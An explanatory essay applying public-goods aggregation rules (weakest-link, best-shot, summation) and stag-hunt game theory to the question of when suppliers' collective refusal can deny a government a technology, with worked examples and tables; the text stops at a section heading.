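# When one willing supplier is enough: weakest-link and best-shot reasoning about collective refusal to supply a state

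## Public goods and the ways contributions combine

A government that wants a technology it cannot make has to buy it, often with a choice of several firms or foreign states that could sell it. Sometimes one of them refuses, because it objects to what the government plans to do or because its own country's law forbids the sale. The practical question is when a refusal stops the government from getting the technology, and when the government can simply buy it from another supplier.

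A *capable supplier* is a firm or state that could provide the technology at a quality the government would accept. A *refusal* is one supplier's decision not to sell the technology, or not to allow a certain use of it. *Denial* is the outcome in which the government does not get the capability from anyone. Each supplier decides only whether to refuse, so denial depends on all their decisions together. Economists analyze outcomes of this sort with the theory of public goods.

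### What a public good is

Economists usually call a good public if one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing away from anyone else's, and if nobody can keep others from enjoying it once it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first property to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. National defence has both properties, while a grain of rice has neither, since whoever eats it uses it up and its owner can lock it away.

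Denying a state a capability is a public good, at least for the people who want it denied. Suppose that some firms, citizens and neighbouring states would all prefer a government to go without a particular surveillance system. If it does, they all benefit, and one party's benefit does not reduce another's. Nor can anyone restrict the benefit to those who contributed to it. A firm that turned down a large contract to supply the system gets the same benefit from its absence as a firm that was never offered one.

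Calling denial a public good does not imply approval of it. Denial harms the government and anyone who relied on the government having the system. More ordinary public goods can also harm some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a playground may be a public bad for neighbours without young children.

Public goods pose a problem because people can enjoy them without paying. Suppose Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out ahead by 25. If Bob pays for it all, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. So Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does: he gets 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and zero instead of a loss of 50 if she doesn't. The same is true for Sally. Economists call it *free riding* when someone takes the benefit and leaves the cost to others.

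A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Bob and Sally's only equilibrium is for neither to pay, which leaves them without a station, although both would be better off if both paid.

### Three ways of adding up

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that the amount of a public good need not be the sum of what individuals contribute, as economists had long assumed. He called the rule that turns individual contributions into the amount of the good the "social composition function". A plainer name is *aggregation rule*.

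His best-known illustration, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Anarchia has no government, and each inhabitant decides how high a dike to build along his own stretch of shore. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. Protection therefore follows the *weakest-link* rule, under which the lowest dike sets the level for the whole island.

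Hirshleifer put the *best-shot* rule at the other extreme. It applies when the community needs one prize above all and any member's effort might win it. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) give the example of research, where the greatest effort makes the breakthrough and everyone can use it. The ordinary case is *summation*.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to illustrate all three ways contributions can combine. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the least effort. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the greatest effort.

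Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n members and X for the total available to all of them. The three rules are then:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose five members contribute 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 units. The top row of the table has the total under each rule, and the other rows change one contribution at a time.

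| Contributions | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 25 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 5, 6, 9 (smallest rises by one) | 26 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 (largest rises by one) | 26 | 2 | 10 |
| 0, 3, 5, 6, 9 (smallest contributor gives up) | 23 | 0 | 9 |

The bottom row shows that when the least generous member stops contributing, the group loses 8 per cent of the total under summation, nothing under best-shot, and everything under weakest-link.

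### Who free-rides under which rule

Hirshleifer then asked how far voluntary contributions fall short of what the group would choose if it weighed everyone's costs and benefits together. He found that this shortfall, which he called underprovision, is considerably milder under weakest-link than under summation, and is worst under best-shot.

The weakest-link half of the result is easiest to see in a game from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer, which Brooks reproduces. Two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2, but only if both contribute. If both do, each nets 1. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and the other gets nothing. Here Bob's temptation has gone: a player who holds back in the hope of living off the other's effort destroys the very thing he hoped to enjoy. Both contributing is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Unfortunately neither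 contributing is one too, because there is no point in being the only one. (There is also a third equilibrium in which each player in effect tosses a coin.)

Varian makes the same point for contributions of any size. Suppose a group has five identical members and a unit of effort costs 1. A member deciding for himself adds effort until one more unit would bring him a benefit of only 1. Under summation, he stops too early for the group, because another unit would also benefit the other four. The group should continue until a further unit brings each member a benefit of only a fifth. Under weakest-link, nobody can raise the level of the good alone. One more unit of the good takes a unit of effort from every member, at a joint cost of 5, so the group should stop when the joint benefit of another unit has fallen to 5, or 1 per member. Each member would choose to stop at the same point. So with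 identical members, the best voluntary outcome under weakest-link is also efficient, however many members there are.

Real members have different costs, which opens a gap between the voluntary and efficient levels of effort. Suppose that four of the five members can supply a unit of effort at a cost of 1 and the fifth at a cost of 3. The efficient level depends on the average cost, 1.4, but the voluntary level depends on the highest cost, because the member who bears it stops first and the others have no reason to continue without him. Since each new member might have the highest cost yet, Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, while summation systems become more reliable. He also finds that the efficient level is lower under weakest-link, where every improvement requires work from everybody. Mild underprovision therefore means that the group gets close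 to the efficient level, which may still be low.

Even the small gap depends on the members reaching the best of many possible equilibria. Suppose the five contributions in the table are instead the dike heights that five islanders would each prefer, given what building costs them. Every common height from 0 to 2 is then a Nash equilibrium. If the other four have built to a height of 1, the fifth gains nothing by building higher and loses by building lower. Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the top of the range, here 2. The correction to his paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), redrew a faulty diagram but kept this conclusion. One argument for it is that if people build in turn and can watch each other, the first builder knows that the rest will match him up to the height they want, so he has no reason to start low. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links,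 good shots and other public good games*, are not persuaded that people will reach the best equilibrium, and point out that experiments have not supported the idea.

Hirshleifer used the result to explain why people have tended to be unusually unselfish in disasters. He argued that when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, the weakest-link rule roughly applies, and people no longer gain by shirking.

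Under best-shot, the incentives are reversed. Only the largest effort counts, so all others are redundant, and in equilibrium everyone but one free-rides. That one provider weighs the cost against only his own benefit. Suppose a vaccine would be worth 100 to each of five countries and would cost any one of them 150 to develop. Together they would gain 500, yet no country will pay for it alone, and five half-finished vaccines would protect nobody. Even where a lone provider would gain, the five must still settle which of them it will be, and each would prefer it to be another. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expect the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot.

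The best-shot half of the finding is less robust than the other half. In Varian's model, where each unit of effort costs a member the same however much he does, best-shot and summation lead to the same result. In both, the member with the most to gain relative to his cost does all the work. Best-shot can be the worse rule only when several people would have contributed under summation, because it wastes every effort except the largest.

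Brooks objects, more basically, that Anarchia is not a weakest-link case at all. A nervous islander can build a dike around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. On Brooks's square island, divided between two owners, this means a dike three sides long instead of two, so the nervous owner pays half as much again and stays dry whatever his neighbour does. Brooks disputes the other stock examples in a similar way. Wartime convoys, which supposedly moved at the speed of the slowest ship, left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on her speed.

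He is probably right about the island, but the formula still holds. His objection also provides a useful test for applying it, which is whether a member can secure the benefit by acting alone. A firm cannot secure denial alone, because it can withhold its own product but not a rival's, which is why denial is treated as a weakest-link good.

### Milder versions

Arce and Sandler doubt that the two extreme rules are common in international affairs and think milder versions fit better. With a *weaker-link* good, the smallest contribution counts most, the second smallest counts next, and so on. A *better-shot* good reverses the order, so the largest contribution counts most, though the others still add something.

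Hirshleifer had already suggested one formula for cases between summation and weakest-link, which ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is weakest-link. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution upwards give something in between. For example, illustrative weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 applied to contributions of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 give a total of 6. If the smallest contributor then gives nothing, the total falls to 4, which is a serious loss, but under the strict weakest-link rule it would fall to zero.

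In one of Arce and Sandler's small games, a weaker-link example, two players can each give 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. One unit from one player is worth 2 to each of them. A second unit from the same player raises that value only to 3, while a matching unit from the other player raises it to 4. The table shows each player's payoff after costs, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 gives 0 | Player 2 gives 1 | Player 2 gives 2 |
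|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives 0** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Player 1 gives 1** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **Player 1 gives 2** | −1, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 |

Seven of the nine cells are Nash equilibria, all except the two in which one player gives 2 and the other gives nothing. Under the strict weakest-link rule, only the three cells in which both players give the same amount would be equilibria. Under the milder rule, the best outcome, with 4 for each player, is still an equilibrium, but free riding is possible again because a player who gives nothing can benefit from the other's contribution. The equilibria depend heavily on the exact numbers. In a second weaker-link example, where a lone first unit is worth 3 instead of 2 and further units mostly add less, the only equilibria in which the players do not randomise have one player giving a single unit and the other nothing, although both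 would do better if each gave 2.

Their better-shot example reverses the comparison. One unit from one player is worth 4 to each. A second unit from the same player raises the value to 7, while a first unit from the other player raises it only to 6. In every equilibrium without randomising, one player gives the full 2 units and the other gives 1 or nothing, but nothing in the game determines which player gives more.

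Arce and Sandler count the enforcement of treaties as weaker-link and their verification as better-shot. This makes sense because smugglers can go where policing is laxest, whereas one state with good satellites can check compliance for everybody. They also classify the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation as better-shot. Sandler (2006), who applies Hirshleifer's idea to weapon proliferation among other defence problems, finds that different aggregation rules can have profoundly different policy implications. Which rule fits non-proliferation depends largely on which act one takes to be the contribution. One powerful government may do most of what is needed if the contribution is diplomatic pressure on a would-be nuclear state, but if it is each exporter's restraint in selling reactors and fuel technology, the exporter with the least restraint matters most.

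## Why denial depends on the most willing supplier

The supplier most willing to sell matters most because a government needs only one seller. Once one capable supplier agrees to sell, the others' refusals no longer affect whether the government gets the technology.

### Access and denial as one fact

Suppose that n capable suppliers each decide whether to sell, and that any one of them could meet the government's whole need. Write sᵢ = 1 if supplier i sells and sᵢ = 0 if it refuses. The government has access as soon as a single s equals 1, so its access is the largest of them:

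Access = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Denial is 1 when access is 0, and 0 when access is 1:

Denial = 1 − max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The same decisions can be written as refusals. Supplier i's refusal is 1 − sᵢ, which is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it sells. Whichever supplier has the largest s has the smallest 1 − s, and therefore:

1 − max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = min(1 − s₁, 1 − s₂, …, 1 − sₙ)

Supply to the government is a best-shot good, set by the largest s value, which makes denial a weakest-link good, set by the smallest refusal. If four of five suppliers refuse, the s values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so supply is 1. The refusals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so denial is 0, the same as if all five had sold.

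People who want the government to have the technology therefore have a large advantage over people who don't. Five suppliers can sell or refuse in 32 combinations, and the government gets the technology in all but the one where they all refuse. If the government can also make the technology itself, it counts as an extra supplier that will never refuse.

A supplier's size does not matter either, as long as it can provide what the state wants. This is unusual among international problems. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the fight against climate change, whereas the world can eradicate polio only if every country takes part. Like a small country with polio, a small arms maker can defeat the collective effort on its own.

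### The odds of a complete refusal

Nobody can be sure in advance which suppliers will refuse. Let pᵢ be the probability that supplier i refuses. If the suppliers decide independently, so that knowing one supplier's choice doesn't help predict another's, the probability of denial is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The table gives this probability when all suppliers are equally likely to refuse. Its last column shows how likely each supplier would have to be to refuse for denial to be 95 per cent likely.

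| Suppliers | Each refuses with probability 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Needed for 95% denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.997 |

Even when each supplier is very likely to refuse, the group often fails to deny supply. If five suppliers each refuse nine times in ten, all five refuse only 59 per cent of the time. With ten such suppliers, the figure falls to 35 per cent.

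When some suppliers are more willing to sell than others, the probability of denial can never exceed the probability that the most willing one refuses. If four suppliers refuse with probability 0.99 and the fifth with probability 0.5, the probability of denial is 0.48. Anyone trying to prevent the sale should focus on the fifth supplier, because raising its probability of refusal by one percentage point raises the probability of denial by almost a full point, about twice as much as the same change in one of the others.

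A supplier is *pivotal* when its choice changes whether denial happens, which happens only if all the others refuse. If there are five independent suppliers and each refuses with probability 0.9, each is pivotal with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. So about a third of the time, a supplier's refusal achieves nothing because another supplier is selling. With ten suppliers, each is pivotal only 39 per cent of the time.

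Independence between suppliers is a strong assumption. Suppliers may be subject to the same law or answer to the same public, which tends to make them refuse together. Suppose that in eight years out of ten the public strongly opposes the sale and each supplier refuses with probability 0.99. In the other two years opposition is weak and the probability is 0.54. Each supplier still refuses nine times in ten overall, but five suppliers now achieve denial 77 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if they decided independently. Ten achieve it 72 per cent of the time instead of 35, so adding suppliers reduces the chance of denial much less.

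Correlation also changes how much blame a seller bears. In the independent case, a supplier that sells has a 66 per cent chance of having undone the refusal alone. In the correlated example the chance is only 16 per cent, because suppliers mostly sell in years when others do too. A seller in the correlated example can therefore usually say truthfully that someone else would have made the sale.

Decisions can also be negatively correlated, for instance if one firm's withdrawal makes the contract more attractive to the rest. In the worst case, no two suppliers ever both sell, so their 10 per cent chances of selling add up. Denial would then succeed half the time with five suppliers and never with ten. At the other extreme, suppliers that always decide alike would achieve denial 90 per cent of the time, however many there are.

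### Honest disagreement is enough

A supplier can break a refusal even without being greedy. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic agent's estimate therefore determines whether the action happens, and harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

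The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) starts from the same comparison in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, noting that the winner may have paid too much, given what all the other participants thought of the item.

Suppose that selling would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that the errors in suppliers' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single supplier sells by mistake if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. It refuses the other 84 per cent of the time, so by the product rule n suppliers all refuse with probability 0.84ⁿ. The chance of a mistaken sale is therefore about 50 per cent with four suppliers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with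 ten, even though none of them is biased or stands to gain.

If the sale would instead do good, with a true value of +1, each supplier wrongly refuses 16 per cent of the time, but all five refuse only once in 10,000 cases. Having many suppliers therefore almost rules out mistaken denial while making mistaken supply likely.

One of the paper's historical cases resembles a refusal to supply. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but thought that undermining nuclear secrecy mattered more. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether they were right. The four governments' restraint failed because of a magazine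 that had never shared it and that they might not have thought to count as a supplier.

The paper also covers the reverse of its main case, an outcome that needs every member's cooperation and that any one member can prevent. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed in the underworld. The paper treats the two cases as formally equivalent with the sign reversed. A sale is an example of both, because the seller supplies the government and defeats the denial in one act.

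To counter the curse, they propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone. One version asks each agent to assume that its decision determines the outcome. A supplier's sale changes the outcome only if every other supplier has refused, so the supplier should estimate the sale's value on the assumption that all the others thought it harmful. In their example, the true value is uncertain, centred on zero and with the same spread as the errors in the agents' estimates. Each of two agents should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

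Another version is a majority vote, which gives the decision to the agent with the middle view instead of the most optimistic one. If five suppliers each independently favour refusal with probability 0.9, at least three of them will favour it 99 per cent of the time, while all five will do so only 59 per cent of the time. But the vote works only if the losing side obeys it. The paper gives the example of five nations, one of which wants to take part in the vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Having each supplier defer to its own country's law doesn't help enough either, because the same problem arises between countries, and the one that thinks best of the action will allow it.

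Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote on leaking them among the people with access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, gives this concession more weight and defends unilateral action in general. The two sides disagree about whether one dissenter should be able to decide for everyone. Whichever side is right, a supplier that dissents from a collective refusal to sell can decide the outcome by making the sale.

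A more serious limit here is that the model treats disagreement as error about a shared goal, when suppliers may want different things. Anomaly criticises Barrett for counting a worldwide ban on therapeutic cloning as a public good when many people may not want one. Similarly, a firm that approves of the government's plans gets no benefit from denial, so it is not free-riding when it sells, and sharing information with it might not change its mind.

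### Partial restraint

So far, all capable suppliers have offered equally good products. Suppose instead that five suppliers offer products with quality scores of 100, 95, 80, 60 and 30. The government buys the best product on offer, so its access is now max(s₁q₁, …, sₙqₙ), where qᵢ is the quality of supplier i's product. If only the best supplier refuses, access falls from 100 to 95. If the best two refuse, it falls to 80, and if the best four refuse, it falls to 30.

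If the best willing supplier refuses, the government therefore loses the difference in quality between that supplier's product and the next best one on offer. Refusals by the other suppliers have no immediate effect, but they matter if the best supplier later withdraws. Whether denial occurs depends on the lowest quality the government would accept. If that is 50, the supplier with a score of 30 does not count as capable, and denial requires the other four to refuse. If it is 97, the best supplier's refusal is enough.

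Suppliers can also restrain themselves by degrees, for instance by selling a weaker version or by spending more or less on keeping their goods away from smugglers. Cornes and Hartley use a single formula that covers the three aggregation rules and everything in between. Economists call it the CES formula, for constant elasticity of substitution, because it describes how easily one contribution can replace another:

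G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here G is the total amount of the good, gᵢ is member i's contribution and βᵢ is the weight on it. The number ρ (rho) determines how the contributions combine. If every weight is 1, G is the sum of the contributions when ρ is 1. G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as ρ rises towards infinity.

Let g measure restraint, from 0 for a supplier that sells freely to 1 for one that refuses completely. Suppose four of five suppliers refuse completely and the fifth does not. The table shows the resulting denial. Each supplier has a weight of one fifth, so that ρ = 1 gives the average instead of the sum and all the figures lie between 0 and 1.

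| Fifth supplier's restraint | Weakest-link | ρ = −5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = 1 (average) | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |

When ρ is −1, a supplier that refuses only partly still leaves denial at 0.83. But for any negative ρ, one that sells freely reduces denial to zero, as under the strict weakest-link rule. Refusals can therefore be just as vulnerable to an outright defector when that rule holds only roughly. A lone defector does limited damage only if ρ is positive. At ρ = 0.5, for example, four complete refusals and one supplier that sells freely leave denial at 0.64.

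Hirshleifer's ranked weights, the other milder version of the weakest-link rule, do not have this feature. In the earlier example, the total fell only from 6 to 4 when the smallest contributor gave nothing. So knowing that a good is "weaker-link" is not enough to determine how much harm a defector can do to it. One also has to know whether the other suppliers' restraint is worth anything to the people who want denial while the defector is selling.

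Cornes and Hartley's analysis also weakens the result that members of a weakest-link group have little reason to free-ride. Suppose each member has an income of 10, and its satisfaction equals the income it keeps times the amount of the public good. Under the strict rule, the best equilibrium is for everyone to contribute 5. If the rule is even slightly softer, there is only one equilibrium. As the softer rule approaches the strict one, each member's contribution in a group of n approaches 10/(n + 1), which is about 1.7 with five members and 0.9 with ten.

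The contributions are so low because each member bears the full cost of an extra unit, which now raises the total by only about 1/n of a unit. If exporting countries each pay to police their own firms, adding countries to the group could therefore reduce what each one spends. It also raises the chance that one of them will want to sell.

### When one willing supplier is not enough

A capable supplier often cannot meet the government's whole need, although the derivation assumed that it could. Suppose that the government wants 100 armoured vehicles and that each of five suppliers can build only 40. Access is then the smaller of 100 and the willing suppliers' combined capacity. Three sellers are enough, so two refusals change nothing. A third refusal leaves the government with 80 vehicles, and a fourth leaves it with 40. Once the spare capacity has gone, each further refusal reduces access,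 much as under summation.

If fewer than 60 vehicles would be useless, the government needs two sellers, and denial needs at least four of the five to refuse. If each refuses independently with probability 0.9, denial succeeds 92 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when all five must refuse. Sandler (2023), in slides for the United Nations, lists such threshold rules as a separate kind of aggregation. Capacity limits apply to goods that take factories and time to make. They do not protect a secret, which one person can give away in full, and they may protect other goods only until a willing supplier expands.

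A refusal also has force when the substitutes are poor. If all four rival products in the earlier example scored 30, the leader's refusal alone would leave the government 70 points worse off. High switching costs have a similar effect, even when the products are equally good. Suppose a system is worth 100 to the government, and retraining staff and rebuilding equipment for a rival's version would cost 30. Refusal by the current supplier would then leave the government 30 worse off. If switching would cost more than 100, the government would do without the system, so the current supplier could deny the capability alone. It might not be able to do so when the government is choosing a supplier for the next contract.

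If a technology has several essential parts, the government needs at least one willing seller for each, and only suppliers of the same part can substitute for each other. Denial therefore succeeds if all the suppliers of any one part refuse. Suppose a system has three parts, with five, four and one capable suppliers, and each supplier refuses independently with probability 0.9. The probability of denial is almost 99 per cent, and the part with a single supplier would give 90 per cent alone. People who want to withhold a complicated system therefore do better to look for the part with the fewest suppliers than to seek agreement among the firms that assemble the whole.

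In each of these cases, the important step is to count the suppliers that could replace the one that refuses. There may be only one capable supplier even in an industry with many companies. A market that looks like a monopoly may also have a second supplier in a country nobody has considered.

### The dispute over classification

Economists disagree about how to classify restraint of this kind. Arce and Sandler call the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation better-shot. Barrett puts non-proliferation in a class called *mutual restraint*, for goods that depend on countries not doing something. In his chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he used only three rules of supply (weakest-link, best-shot and summation) and discussed mutual restraint as a problem of incentives. In his book a year later, he gave mutual restraint its own chapter,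 separate from the one on weakest links. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the book's full table, which lists non-proliferation with the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing, and puts securing nuclear materials under weakest link.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the authors have different actors' conduct in mind. Better-shot fits diplomatic pressure on a would-be nuclear state, while Barrett's class fits a state's decision not to build a bomb. Each state that abstains probably makes the world somewhat safer even if another does not, so these decisions combine more like a sum. Guarding nuclear materials is closest to refusing a sale, because a thief can go to the worst-guarded store just as a buyer can go to the most willing seller.

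Mutual restraint is a kind of act, while weakest-link is a rule for how acts combine, so one policy can be described in both ways. Barrett's 2006 chapter, for example, treats limits on ozone-destroying chemicals as both mutual restraint and summation. A refusal to sell is also an act of restraint, and it follows the weakest-link rule when any one seller would be enough to supply the state.

Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, hold that the aggregation rule affects both the prospects for supplying a good and the kind of intervention it needs. If denial were better-shot, a determined leader could provide most of it. For weakest-link goods, Barrett recommends universal minimum standards and, in some cases, financial help for members that cannot meet them. Because everyone must take part, it also matters whether states are bound by default. Regulations adopted by the World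 Health Organization's assembly bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them, whereas a country normally has to choose to join a treaty.

Barrett's table lists treaties, norms and customary law for mutual restraint, with no need for financing. The financing entry fits suppliers badly, because refusing a contract loses them money even though it takes no effort. His account of the ozone agreement is a better guide. Richer countries paid developing countries for the extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, and countries that did not join faced trade restrictions.

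In Barrett's discussion of smallpox, a country might see little point in eliminating the disease at home while it persisted abroad. The most useful test in his chapter is whether the country would eliminate it once all the others had. If it would, the countries are in what Barrett calls a coordination game, and each needs only confidence that the others will act. If it would not, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, like Bob and Sally with their radio station. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so they need some means of enforcement.

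Eradicating smallpox and refusing to sell to a government can both follow the same weakest-link formula, but the formula leaves out the incentives of the last participant. The last country with smallpox had a reason to eliminate the disease, because it could then stop paying for vaccination permanently. A supplier whose rivals had all refused to sell would have a reason to keep selling, because it would get all of the government's business.

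## Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Hirshleifer expected weakest-link groups to do fairly well because a member who holds back destroys the benefit he hoped to enjoy for free. A supplier that sells despite a collective refusal also destroys a benefit, but it wins a contract, and the government will pay most when every rival refuses. So each time a rival refuses, it becomes more important that the remaining suppliers refuse too, and more profitable for them to sell.

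Wang (2025), in *Coalition Formation in Coercive Trade*, uses a standard model of competition to show how trade restrictions reward exporters that evade them. One bloc of exporting states restricts its sales to a target country while another evades the restrictions. Each bloc chooses how much to ship, and the price falls as the total rises. Suppose, for example, that the price is 12 minus the total shipped and that each unit costs 3. Without restrictions, each bloc ships 3 units at a price of 6 and earns a profit of 9. If the restrictions add 3 to the first bloc's unit cost, it ships only 1 unit, while the other ships 4 at a price of 7 and earns 16. If they add 4.5, the first bloc ships nothing and the other earns 20.25, more than twice its original profit. Wang finds that tighter restrictions can still reduce evasion if the risk of detection rises steeply with the amount shipped, but that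 they increase evasion if that risk hardly rises.

### One game in full

Several suppliers decide at the same time whether to sell. Denial is worth v to each of them. Any supplier that refuses loses 1 because the government retaliates, perhaps by dropping it from other contracts. A supplier that sells earns 5 if it is the only seller and 2 otherwise.

| | All the others refuse | At least one other sells |
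|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | v − 1 | −1 |
| **Sell** | 5 | 2 |

Let π be the chance that all the others refuse. On average, refusing brings a supplier vπ − 1, and selling brings it 5π + 2(1 − π), which is 2 + 3π. Refusing is at least as good as selling if vπ − 1 ≥ 2 + 3π. When v is greater than 3, this means:

π ≥ 3/(v − 3)

With v = 3, selling is better than refusing by exactly 3, whatever π is. Even a supplier that is certain its rivals will refuse gets 2 by refusing and 5 by selling. All the suppliers therefore sell, as in a prisoners' dilemma, although v = 3 is a borderline case because each supplier gets 2 whether all sell or all refuse. For any v between 3 and 6, they all still sell, but each would be better off if all refused. If v is 5, for instance, each would get 4 if all refused, but because a lone seller can earn 5, all of them sell and each gets only 2.

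With v = 8, a supplier whose rivals all refuse gets 7 by refusing and 5 by selling, so universal refusal is a Nash equilibrium. Universal sale is also an equilibrium, because a supplier that refused alone would get −1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag, but any of whom can leave to catch a hare alone. Refusing is now worthwhile only if π is at least 0.6.

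Because π is the chance that *all* the rivals refuse, the chance that each one refuses must be higher than π. If the rivals decide independently, a supplier with four of them must think each about 88 per cent likely to refuse, and a supplier with nine must think each about 94 per cent likely. The table shows how these requirements change with the value of denial.

| Value of denial (v) | Needed chance that all others refuse | Needed for each of four rivals | Needed for each of nine rivals |
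|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

A supplier that values denial at 18, more than three times what a lone seller earns, must still be quite confident that all nine rivals will refuse before it refuses too. Its rivals are making the same calculation about it. If each of five suppliers thinks each of the others is 85 per cent likely to refuse, the probability π that the other four all refuse is 0.52. If each values denial at v = 8, all five then sell, although each would have preferred that all five refuse.

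### How doubt spreads

Would you accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines? You would both gain if you both accepted, but van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. On average, the bet pays only if the stranger is more than 90 per cent likely to accept.

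They also show how a little uncertainty can settle which equilibrium the players reach. Suppliers' estimates of how profitable the sale would be differ slightly. A supplier with a high enough estimate would sell whatever its rivals did. A supplier whose estimate falls just short of that level knows that a rival's may be higher, so it sells for fear of refusing alone. A supplier with a slightly lower estimate fears that rivals like this one will sell, so it sells too, and the reasoning continues downwards. Similar reasoning runs upwards from estimates so low that a supplier would refuse whatever its rivals did. The two lines of reasoning meet at the estimate where a supplier would be indifferent between selling and refusing if every number of refusing rivals, from none to all, were equally likely.

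With n suppliers, the chance that all the others refuse is then taken to be 1/n. Refusing is worthwhile only if 1/n is at least 3/(v − 3), so v must be at least 3n + 3. The minimum is 9 for two suppliers, 18 for five and 33 for ten. At v = 8, even two suppliers would both sell and get 2 each, although each would have got 7 if both had refused.

The result depends on the kind of uncertainty, as van Damme and Carlsson acknowledge. In another version of the hunt, each hunter has a small, separate chance ε of coming across an unusually tempting hare. All the other hunters then stay at their posts with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, and cooperation can survive if this probability is high enough. For suppliers with v = 8, it must be at least 0.6, so each can have up to a 12 per cent chance of a private reason to sell if there are five of them, and about 5.5 per cent if there are ten. Suppliers probably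 face both kinds of uncertainty. A new tender whose value every firm is trying to estimate looks more like the shared kind, while a cash shortage at one firm looks more like the separate kind.

In some stag hunts, larger groups encourage cooperation. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, study cases where a fixed number of participants is enough. In their example, people decide whether to join an online platform for practising a language. Staying out is worth 0.6, while joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 if nobody else does. A few enthusiasts always join. The more people someone expects, the safer it is to join, and when the expected number is above about 6.4, everyone who was undecided joins. A refusal has the same threshold of 0.6 at v = 8, but it needs every supplier to take part, so each additional supplier is one more that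 might sell.

### The supplier that cares least

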